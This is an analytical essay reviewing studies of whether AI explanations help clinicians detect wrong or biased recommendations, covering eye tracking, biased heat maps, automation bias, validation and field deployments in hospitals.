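*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied 19 doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses in a mock intensive care unit. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations: how strongly the AI preferred its recommendation to the alternatives, how predicted mortality changed with the dose, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past cases. The doctor could then change the doses. The AI was fictitious, and it recommended dangerous doses for two of the six patients.

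The doctors looked at the explanations, and each type drew three to six times as much gaze as its size would predict by chance. When the recommendation was unsafe, the doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen more often, with 962 fixations per scenario compared with 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, which was not a clear difference. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, but this may overstate its role. If 75 and 94 are averages for a single explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%. The experiment was also too small to detect a difference of that size.

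On average, the doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe (0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than when it was safe (0.04). They may not have needed an explanation to depart from the unsafe recommendations, because those doses were deliberately extreme. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

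A serious limitation of the experiment is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, because varying them would have required more experimental groups. Even a doctor who studied the explanations closely could not have used them to tell which recommendations to reject. The experiment therefore supports the first premise, at least for explanations shown on a 60-inch screen beside the bed, but it cannot show what doctors do when an explanation contains signs that the recommendation is unsafe.

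### Why an odd explanation doesn't mean a wrong answer

The second premise fails whenever a wrong prediction comes with a normal-looking explanation. Suppose the software reports pneumonia and highlights a shadow in the right lower lung, but the shadow is a tumour. The heat map would look the same for a real pneumonia, because it shows only a location. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that people too readily assume the model used the feature they would have used themselves. Written rationales can mislead too, as when GPT-4V justified wrong skin diagnoses.

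The AI can also give an odd explanation for a correct answer. A model that reports pneumonia in everyone over 80 will be right about an 85-year-old who has it, and its heat map will look just as strange as it would for a healthy 85-year-old. The map shows that the model's method is bad, but the doctor still has to find out whether this patient is ill.

Some invented numbers show how much an odd map is worth. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and the heat map looks odd on 60% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones:

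| | Map looks odd | Map looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Prediction right | 135 | 765 |

A prediction with an odd map has a 60 / (60 + 135) = 31% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for predictions in general. An odd map is therefore a good reason to look again, but not to reject the prediction outright. The other 40 errors come with normal-looking maps, which may reassure the doctor.

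Explanations expose some kinds of error better than others. If a nurse types a temperature of 39°C for a patient whose temperature is 37°C, a bar chart that shows 12 points for fever makes the mistake easy to see. The doctor knows the true value and doesn't need to understand how the model works. The second premise is most plausible for errors like this, where the explanation includes a fact that the doctor can compare with the patient.

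### Biased models and heat maps of bones

The best-known test of the third premise is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), in which the researchers made the warning as obvious as they could. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working properly. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

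As The Hospitalist reports, the first two vignettes had no AI input and measured the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six included AI predictions, and the ninth had advice from a hypothetical colleague. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model. In the other three, one of the three diagnoses came from a model with a built-in bias. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions, and each clinician saw only one:

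- The pneumonia model always gave a high probability if the patient was 80 or older.
- The heart failure model always gave a high probability if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- The COPD model always gave a high probability if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one from the pneumonia model, which the team had actually trained to predict age. The map highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

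Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (the figures in the table are rounded), but this improvement was not significant, according to Healthcare Dive. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. A biased prediction may also lower accuracy by more than 11.3 points. If that figure averages all three diagnoses and the two unbiased ones were no less accurate than at baseline, accuracy on the biased diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

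On these averages, a model without heat maps would help overall if its bias affected fewer than about 20% of patients, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. But an average across all patients would not show that the harm fell entirely on one group, such as patients over 80, while other patients benefited.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious explanations and stop relying on the model. Her comment to the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating" may explain why they did not. To see age bias in a heat map that highlights bones, a clinician has to know, without help from the map, that the colours mark what the model used, that pneumonia doesn't show in the collarbones, and that bone density reveals age.

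This study tested heat maps on clinicians who were not radiologists, and a sentence such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better. Clinicians also saw only three biased vignettes, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' benefit ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible. The study therefore does not rule out that some explanation could expose a biased model. A hospital that buys heat maps for the same kind of staff has less reason for optimism, because even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the biased AI.

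Written explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch errors either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes an experiment in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

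The third premise may hold only for experts. If Xu is right that experts check an explanation against their own knowledge while novices are persuaded by it, explanations expose errors mainly to the people already most likely to spot them.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Jabbour and colleagues' results cannot show which premise failed. Some clinicians may have overlooked the highlighted bones, and others may have noticed them and followed the prediction anyway. The second reaction would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Human-factors researchers first studied this bias in aviation, where people make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors when they follow the machine's instruction even though other evidence contradicts it.

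In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots of computerised aircraft on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who studies explanations through interviews, because a doctor who accepted the software's diagnosis without checking the lung might sincerely report having checked it.

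In the clearest comparison, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) had 80 students monitor gauges and respond to events in a simple flight simulator. Half also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The other half had only the gauges, which were always correct. Students without the computer performed better. Those with it missed events that it failed to report and followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

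An explanation can help only with the second of these failures. If the pneumonia software misses a collapsed lung, it produces no alert, so there is no explanation for the doctor to question. Commission errors may occur because people stop checking other evidence, check it but give it too little weight, or look straight at it without taking it in. An explanation might help with the first problem by reminding the doctor what to check, but for a doctor who looks at the evidence without taking it in, it only adds another item to the screen.

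Warnings and extra staff offer limited protection against automation bias. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training some participants about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, and two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

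Doctors show the same tendency with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six vignettes each. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with error-free recommendations, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced this loss.

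Explanations may even make people more willing to follow wrong advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which non-clinicians were more influenced by advice that came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. People may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice on antidepressants. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists overrode wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with the standard output.

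### When doctors saw the patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn which AI advice to override once they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

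In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
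|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels and came to believe them. In the first experiment, their own choices helped produce misleading evidence. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they would have seen about 19 of those 30 recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. These totals seemed to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only, which were both 70%.

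In the second experiment, the physicians could have discovered that the drug was useless by comparing treated with untreated patients. On average, though, they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and most treated patients recovered. They gave the drug a rating of 67.6 in that group. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

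The AI gave no explanations, so these experiments do not test whether a good one would have helped. The physicians also saw only a label and an outcome, whereas doctors in practice know their patients' histories and can ask colleagues. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and the physicians may reasonably have assumed that someone had. Still, recovery rates should expose a bad label, and these physicians received them immediately, while a doctor on a ward may wait weeks for an outcome or never learn it.

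### Validation and checkable advice

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that hospitals should not depend on explanations of individual predictions to ensure safety. They recommend thorough validation instead, which means testing the model's accuracy on patients outside its training data, including patients from other hospitals. Doctors similarly prescribe paracetamol because long experience and trials have established what it does, although pharmacologists do not fully understand how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues do think explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

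Validation would expose the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia model without anyone having to interpret a heat map. If a tester ran the model on 100 patients over 80 without pneumonia, it would report pneumonia in all 100. In the experiment, 226 clinicians saw explanations of biased models, which gave them little protection against the models' errors. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a hospital uses a model.

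Validation has gaps too. Testers have to think of the right groups to examine, and few would think to compare X-rays by the filter applied to them. Detecting rare failures takes many cases. If a model makes no serious error on *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 1% after 300 patients. A model that passed its tests may also fail after a hospital buys a new scanner. Even when the validation results still apply, a doctor can't tell from a group average whether the model is right about a particular patient.

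Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI unless they help people verify its answer. A doctor who fully understands a bar chart of how the model weighed its inputs may still not know whether the patient has pneumonia. Marks on a scan, like those in Gaube and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, can help even if they reveal nothing about how the model works, because the doctor can check them against the image. By this standard, an explanation's value depends on whether checking it is faster than making the diagnosis from scratch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to use an explanation to verify advice when the explanation is easy to take in.

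One experiment outside medicine fits this account. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people predicted incomes and identified occupations from biographies. When the AI was wrong, explanations listing important features made people less accurate than they were without AI. Explanations showing similar examples did not reduce accuracy this way, perhaps because people could compare the examples with the case in front of them.

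Language models make checking harder. Ashoo separates it into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claim, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step takes a few clicks, but the third may require the doctor to rebuild the whole argument, so Ashoo questions how much work the AI has saved. A doctor under time pressure will probably check only the citations, and the recommendation can be wrong even if they are all accurate.

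### Independent review and human oversight in law

US law includes a version of the safety argument. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption, making it more lenient in some respects. For instance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software just because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The independent review condition remains because it is part of the statute.

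The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map cannot free X-ray software from device regulation. For software that can qualify, the FDA's guidance recommends describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how well it did in validation. Such a description is closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues want than to a SHAP chart. But the legal condition is that clinicians have the opportunity to review a recommendation, and in the experiments above, clinicians who had that opportunity often missed the error.

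The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to correct AI systems. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Under the Act, these people should also remain aware of automation bias. Vinas and colleagues cite the Act's oversight requirement as a reason for testing whether physicians correct an AI. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

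The evidence from Skitka's crews and the Pakistani physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Yet doctors may be blamed when that safeguard fails. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, stating that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI. The policy also acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

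### Making clinicians think before they see the advice

People may accept an AI's advice because they do not stop to think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, that are meant to make them stop and think. One design had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

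Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. A hospital that chose its software by satisfaction score would therefore tend to reject the safest version. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so they may do least for the people most likely to accept advice without thinking. They also take time. A ten-second delay on each of 100 X-rays adds about 17 minutes to a radiologist's day, and most of that time is wasted if the software is usually right.

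There is little clinical evidence for having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Deciding first may also make doctors slower to accept a correction, so it probably makes most sense where wrong advice is especially dangerous and doctors have the time.

### Showing cases for the clinician to match

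Another approach builds checking into the display. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) showed doctors the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of it. The doctors had to judge whether the patient's X-ray matched. If the AI reports a collapsed lung and the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the four examples, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

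The 69 participants were 25 radiologists and 44 doctors from other specialties. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four conditions, by choosing from 14 options. The AI was right about two thirds of the X-rays. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Display | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
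| Prediction only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Prediction with heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Prediction with matching cases | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Matching cases did best when the AI was right but gave no extra benefit when it was wrong. Accuracy with the method was 70% on the X-rays the AI got right, though Solomon and colleagues describe this as its overall accuracy. Across all X-rays, accuracy was about three percentage points higher than with the prediction alone, and the accuracies being compared had standard errors of six or seven points. The method looked more useful when doctors were unsure of themselves. They were then right about 30% of the time with matching cases, compared with about 15% with the prediction alone.

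When the AI was wrong, doctors using it were about as accurate as doctors without it. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the doctors using it fell back on their own expertise. But the X-rays the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Unaided doctors diagnosed only 24% of them correctly, which left little room for wrong advice to lower accuracy.

All four examples show the diagnosis that the AI predicted, so they make that diagnosis easier to imagine even when it is wrong. A doctor who has nothing to compare them with may see a resemblance that isn't there. Designers could add examples of the second most likely diagnosis so that the doctor can judge which diagnosis the patient's X-ray matches better, but the doctor would then have eight examples to look at instead of four.

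### Showing the system's record on similar cases

Software can also warn the doctor without explaining its reasoning. In a controlled study, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) gave 272 participants an AI and described its performance in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when shown how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when it was wrong but confident. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

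For the pneumonia software, such a display might read "right on 90% of all X-rays, but on only 12 of the last 20 taken with a portable machine". The doctor doesn't have to work out from a heat map that the model makes more errors on portable X-rays. The record is a kind of validation result for patients like this one, so it partly fills the gap between a group average and a decision about an individual. Participants in the study made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better, whereas explanations often increase reported understanding without improving decisions.

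Gurney and colleagues write for physicians, but their abstract does not describe the 272 participants as clinicians, so the result needs repeating with doctors and real patients. To build the record, the hospital must also find out what each earlier patient really had, and for many patients nobody does. Someone must then decide which cases count as similar. If the software groups X-rays by the patient's age when the portable machine is causing the errors, the record will look reassuring for the X-rays the AI tends to misread.

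A narrow definition of similarity leaves few cases from which to estimate the model's accuracy. If the model was correct on 12 of 20 similar X-rays, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 36% to 81%, so the doctor can't tell whether it is worse than a coin toss on these X-rays or nearly as good as usual. A broader definition gives a more precise estimate but may hide the group on which the model fails.

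## Explanations in everyday clinical work

Most of the experiments described so far gave clinicians one patient at a time and nothing else to do. In a hospital, clinicians see explanations during a workflow, which covers who does what, when, with what information and with what interruptions. For the feverish patient's X-ray, a radiographer might take the image at two in the morning, and the software would then score it. A junior doctor opens the image between phone calls and starts antibiotics. A radiologist reports on it later that morning, and a consultant decides on the ward round whether to continue the treatment. The explanation could reach any or none of these people, and each would need it for a different purpose.

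### Why vignette results may not carry over

The most obvious difference between everyday clinical work and a laboratory study is time pressure. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that errors may go unchecked in busy screening programmes if clinicians do not systematically look at the explanations. It also describes usability studies in which clinicians working under realistic time limits often struggled to interpret the explanations. Researchers can recreate some of this pressure in a laboratory. *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) examines how workload affects reliance on explainable AI when people have several tasks at once.

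Disease is also much rarer on a ward than in most vignette studies. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of patients who are about to deteriorate and for 10% of those who are not. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients in each setting.

| | Vignette study | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 20 |
| True alerts | 400 | 16 |
| False alerts | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 89% | 14% |

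The model is equally good in both columns and would have the same AUC. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports AUCs from 0.72 to 0.90 for one popular type of model, but AUC alone does not determine how many false alerts a nurse will receive.

On this ward, nurses would see about six explanations of false alerts for every explanation of a true one. Many would develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because most earlier ones were false. An explanation that made every alert more convincing would waste their time. One that let a nurse recognise a false alert in five seconds would be more useful on the ward than it would appear in a vignette study with 50 false alerts.

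In vignette studies, one person usually makes the decision. In a hospital, a nurse may see the explanation and describe it by phone to the doctor who decides, so a heat map that works well on a screen may be no use to the doctor. Clinicians also persuade one another, and a senior doctor's opinion may outweigh anything the software shows.

An hour-long experiment measures clinicians' first impressions of a model's explanations. Over several months, they may learn to read the explanations quickly, discover which of the model's errors the explanations reveal, or stop looking at them.

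### A time budget

Suppose an explanation adds 20 seconds per case and a radiologist reads 60 cases in a session:

60 × 20 seconds = 20 minutes

The value of those 20 minutes depends on how many errors the explanation prevents. If it raises accuracy by three percentage points, it prevents 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 errors per session, or about one error for every 11 minutes. If it raises accuracy by one point, preventing each error takes about 33 minutes.

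When disease is rare, clinicians may have to read far more explanations for each error prevented. For example, an explanation might help only with diseased cases, preventing five errors in every 100 of them. If half the cases in a reader study have the disease, the explanation would prevent one error per 40 cases. In a screening clinic where one case in 100 has the disease, it would prevent one error per 2,000 cases.

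| | Reader study | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases per session | 30 | 0.6 |
| Errors prevented per session | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Reading time per error prevented | 13 minutes | 11 hours |

Finding a cancer early might still be worth eleven hours of a radiologist's time. But the hospital should compare it with other uses of the same time, such as a second radiologist's opinion on the most difficult cases.

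Showing the explanation only on request would save time. If the radiologist disagrees with the software on 12 of the 60 cases and opens the explanation only for those, reading explanations takes four minutes instead of 20. But a radiologist who makes the same mistake as the software will not open the explanation.

Explanations can also affect speed without affecting accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians made simulated diagnoses with a conversational AI that presented its reasons in different formats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Decision trees were associated with lower mental effort, while flowcharts took more effort and time. The physicians preferred highlighted text and trusted it more. How much the format affected speed depended on how reliable the AI was, so the fastest format in one system may not be the fastest in another.

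*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows*, published in *Human Factors* in April 2026, examined how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, diagnostic accuracy, opinions and workflow. The study covers treatment as well as diagnosis, which matters because a doctor who saves time on the diagnosis may lose it when choosing a therapy.

### Sleep recordings with transparent and opaque assistance

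In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) measured time and accuracy on a task professionals do every day. Eight sleep scorers, all with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, looked for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Each worked remotely and scored about three hours of sleep from four patients, using real recordings from a German clinic.

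The software marked where it predicted that arousals began. The opaque version showed scorers only these marks, while the transparent version also showed the model's confidence over time, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and charts of the signals that had most influenced it. Scorers used the software either from the start or as a quality check after scoring the recording alone.

The table shows the results measured against the clinic's own annotations. The F1 score combines the share of marked arousals that are real with the share of real arousals that the scorer marked. A perfect score is 1.

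| Assistance | Median time | F1, scorer with AI | F1, AI alone | Scorer's F1 as a share of the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 18 min | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Transparent, from the start | 36 min | 0.54 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Opaque, as a later check | 38 min | 0.52 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Transparent, as a later check | 66 min | 0.59 | 0.66 | 90% |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a later check. That figure comes from the last column (90% against 69%). The scorers' own F1 was only 13% higher with transparency (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the apparent improvement came from the AI doing worse on the recording used for the transparent check, which made the scorers look better by comparison. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with the transparent version.

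Even the 13% may have little to do with transparency. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and all eight scorers saw the same recording within a condition. If the recording in the transparent check was easier to score, every scorer would have done better on it regardless of what the software displayed. Kraft and colleagues could have separated the effect of transparency from that of the recording by rotating the recordings across conditions, as Kayser and colleagues did with their X-rays.

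The result also depends on the reference standard. The AI was trained on the clinic's annotations, and the later check raised scorers' average F1 against those annotations from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the participants' unaided scoring and the clinic's annotations, and against it the average was 0.57 both before and after the check. Scorers found more of the real arousals but also accepted many false ones. The consensus somewhat favours unaided scoring because it includes the scorers' own earlier marks. Still, the scorers may mainly have learned one clinic's style of annotation from the AI.

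For diagnosis, doctors mostly use the number of arousals per hour of sleep. Transparency did not significantly affect the accuracy of this count. Using the AI as a later check reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points compared with using it from the start, although different recordings may account for part of the reduction.

Transparent sessions took about twice as long as opaque ones. Some of the extra time came from the study's rules, which required scorers to engage with the explanations, and the scorers sped up after the first few. They still rated transparent help as more useful (9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for opaque help). Six of the eight wanted help from the start, which was faster but led to less accurate counts.

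In the last session, one scorer, without being asked to, reviewed only the arousals that the AI had marked and finished in five minutes. The shortcut worked because the AI did well on that recording. On the full night of another recording in the study, the AI missed about a quarter of the arousals, and a scorer using the same shortcut would have missed them too. A vignette study that shows participants only the cases flagged by the AI could not reveal this behaviour.

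### Eighteen months in a children's clinic

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a case study for the software-engineering conference ICSE-SEIP 2026, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a team trying to find out which explanation clinicians needed. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed the developers, sat in on their meetings and spent 73 hours watching clinicians at a Norwegian hospital. Three clinicians used the system with nine infants. They saw each prediction only after deciding on further care, so that the untested model would have little influence on treatment.

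The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The developers then showed them only the prediction and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model's prediction matched the clinicians' view that the risk was low, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the clinicians were slightly worried, but the model predicted a risk of 1%. One clinician asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

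One clinician thought an infant showed signs of cerebral palsy, and two did not. The first clinician replayed a ten-second stretch of video three times, pointing at the screen, until the others saw the signs too. After watching this disagreement, the developers built a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts the model rated as high risk.

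For the third infant, the model estimated an overall risk of 8%, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist and judged it harmless without other signs. For the eighth infant, the model estimated a 76% risk, but the clinicians considered the risk low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one said. She watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

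The graph suited the workflow because these clinicians already settled disagreements by replaying video. It also gave them something they could check, like the marked bleeds on head CT scans in the 2024 experiment by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues. The graph did not show what in those seconds had raised the risk. The clinicians saw a clenched fist, but the model may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and give its predictions too much weight.

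The study shows how to find out what clinicians want, but not whether the graph improved their decisions. Clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is between one and two years old, and Sporsem and colleagues do not report who was right about the eighth infant. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have the condition, so there was a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of the nine had it. Replaying the video also took extra time, which is easier to find in a specialist clinic with few patients than in an emergency department.

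### Falling use in an emergency department

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested SHAKED in a busy emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with access to SHAKED and one working as usual. Yesil also reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers found no adverse events.

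Clinicians' use of the system nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. A physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Fatigue can explain only part of the decline in use that Yesil attributes to it. Physicians get tired during a shift and recover before the next one, so tiredness does not explain why they used the system less in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have found that its advice, though appropriate, seldom told them anything new. They were also selective, not just tired, since the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

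The trial compared a unit that had the whole system with a unit that had none of it, so it cannot show whether better explanations would have kept physicians interested or whether more text would have driven them away sooner. It does show that a hospital should not expect clinicians to read every explanation. If they open the system for only 30% of patients, its explanations, however good, can't affect decisions about the other 70%.

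### Stages of field evaluation

Researchers can move an explanation into practice in stages. At each stage they can learn something they could not have learned earlier, and the risk to patients rises only after they have dealt with the more obvious problems.

| Stage | What happens | What researchers can learn about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of work | Researchers watch clinicians, with or without a prototype | Who would need it, for which decision, and when they would have time to read it |
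| Simulation | Clinicians treat mock or archived patients under realistic conditions | Whether they notice, understand and use it under pressure |
| Silent running | The software analyses current patients but clinicians do not see the output | How often it would appear, and whether it reveals faulty data or false alerts |
| Small live study | A few clinicians use it in patient care | Whether they open it, when they stop and what they do next |
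| Randomised rollout | Chance decides who gets which version | Whether it improves decisions or patients' health |

The Norwegian study shows the value of observation. Seeing clinicians replay the video gave the developers an idea that interviews had not. But observation is slow, and people may behave differently when watched.

A simulation can include interruptions, a full waiting list and colleagues to consult. In the mock intensive care unit where doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, researchers could test dangerous recommendations without putting real patients at risk. Opinions collected after a simulation are less informative than behaviour observed during it. *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology* reports a survey conducted after a simulated validation of cancer models. Of 65 responses, 49% agreed that the model could fit into the existing workflow, and only 23% agreed that they did not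 miss additional explanations. This is good evidence that many respondents wanted explanations, but they might not read them during a full clinic.

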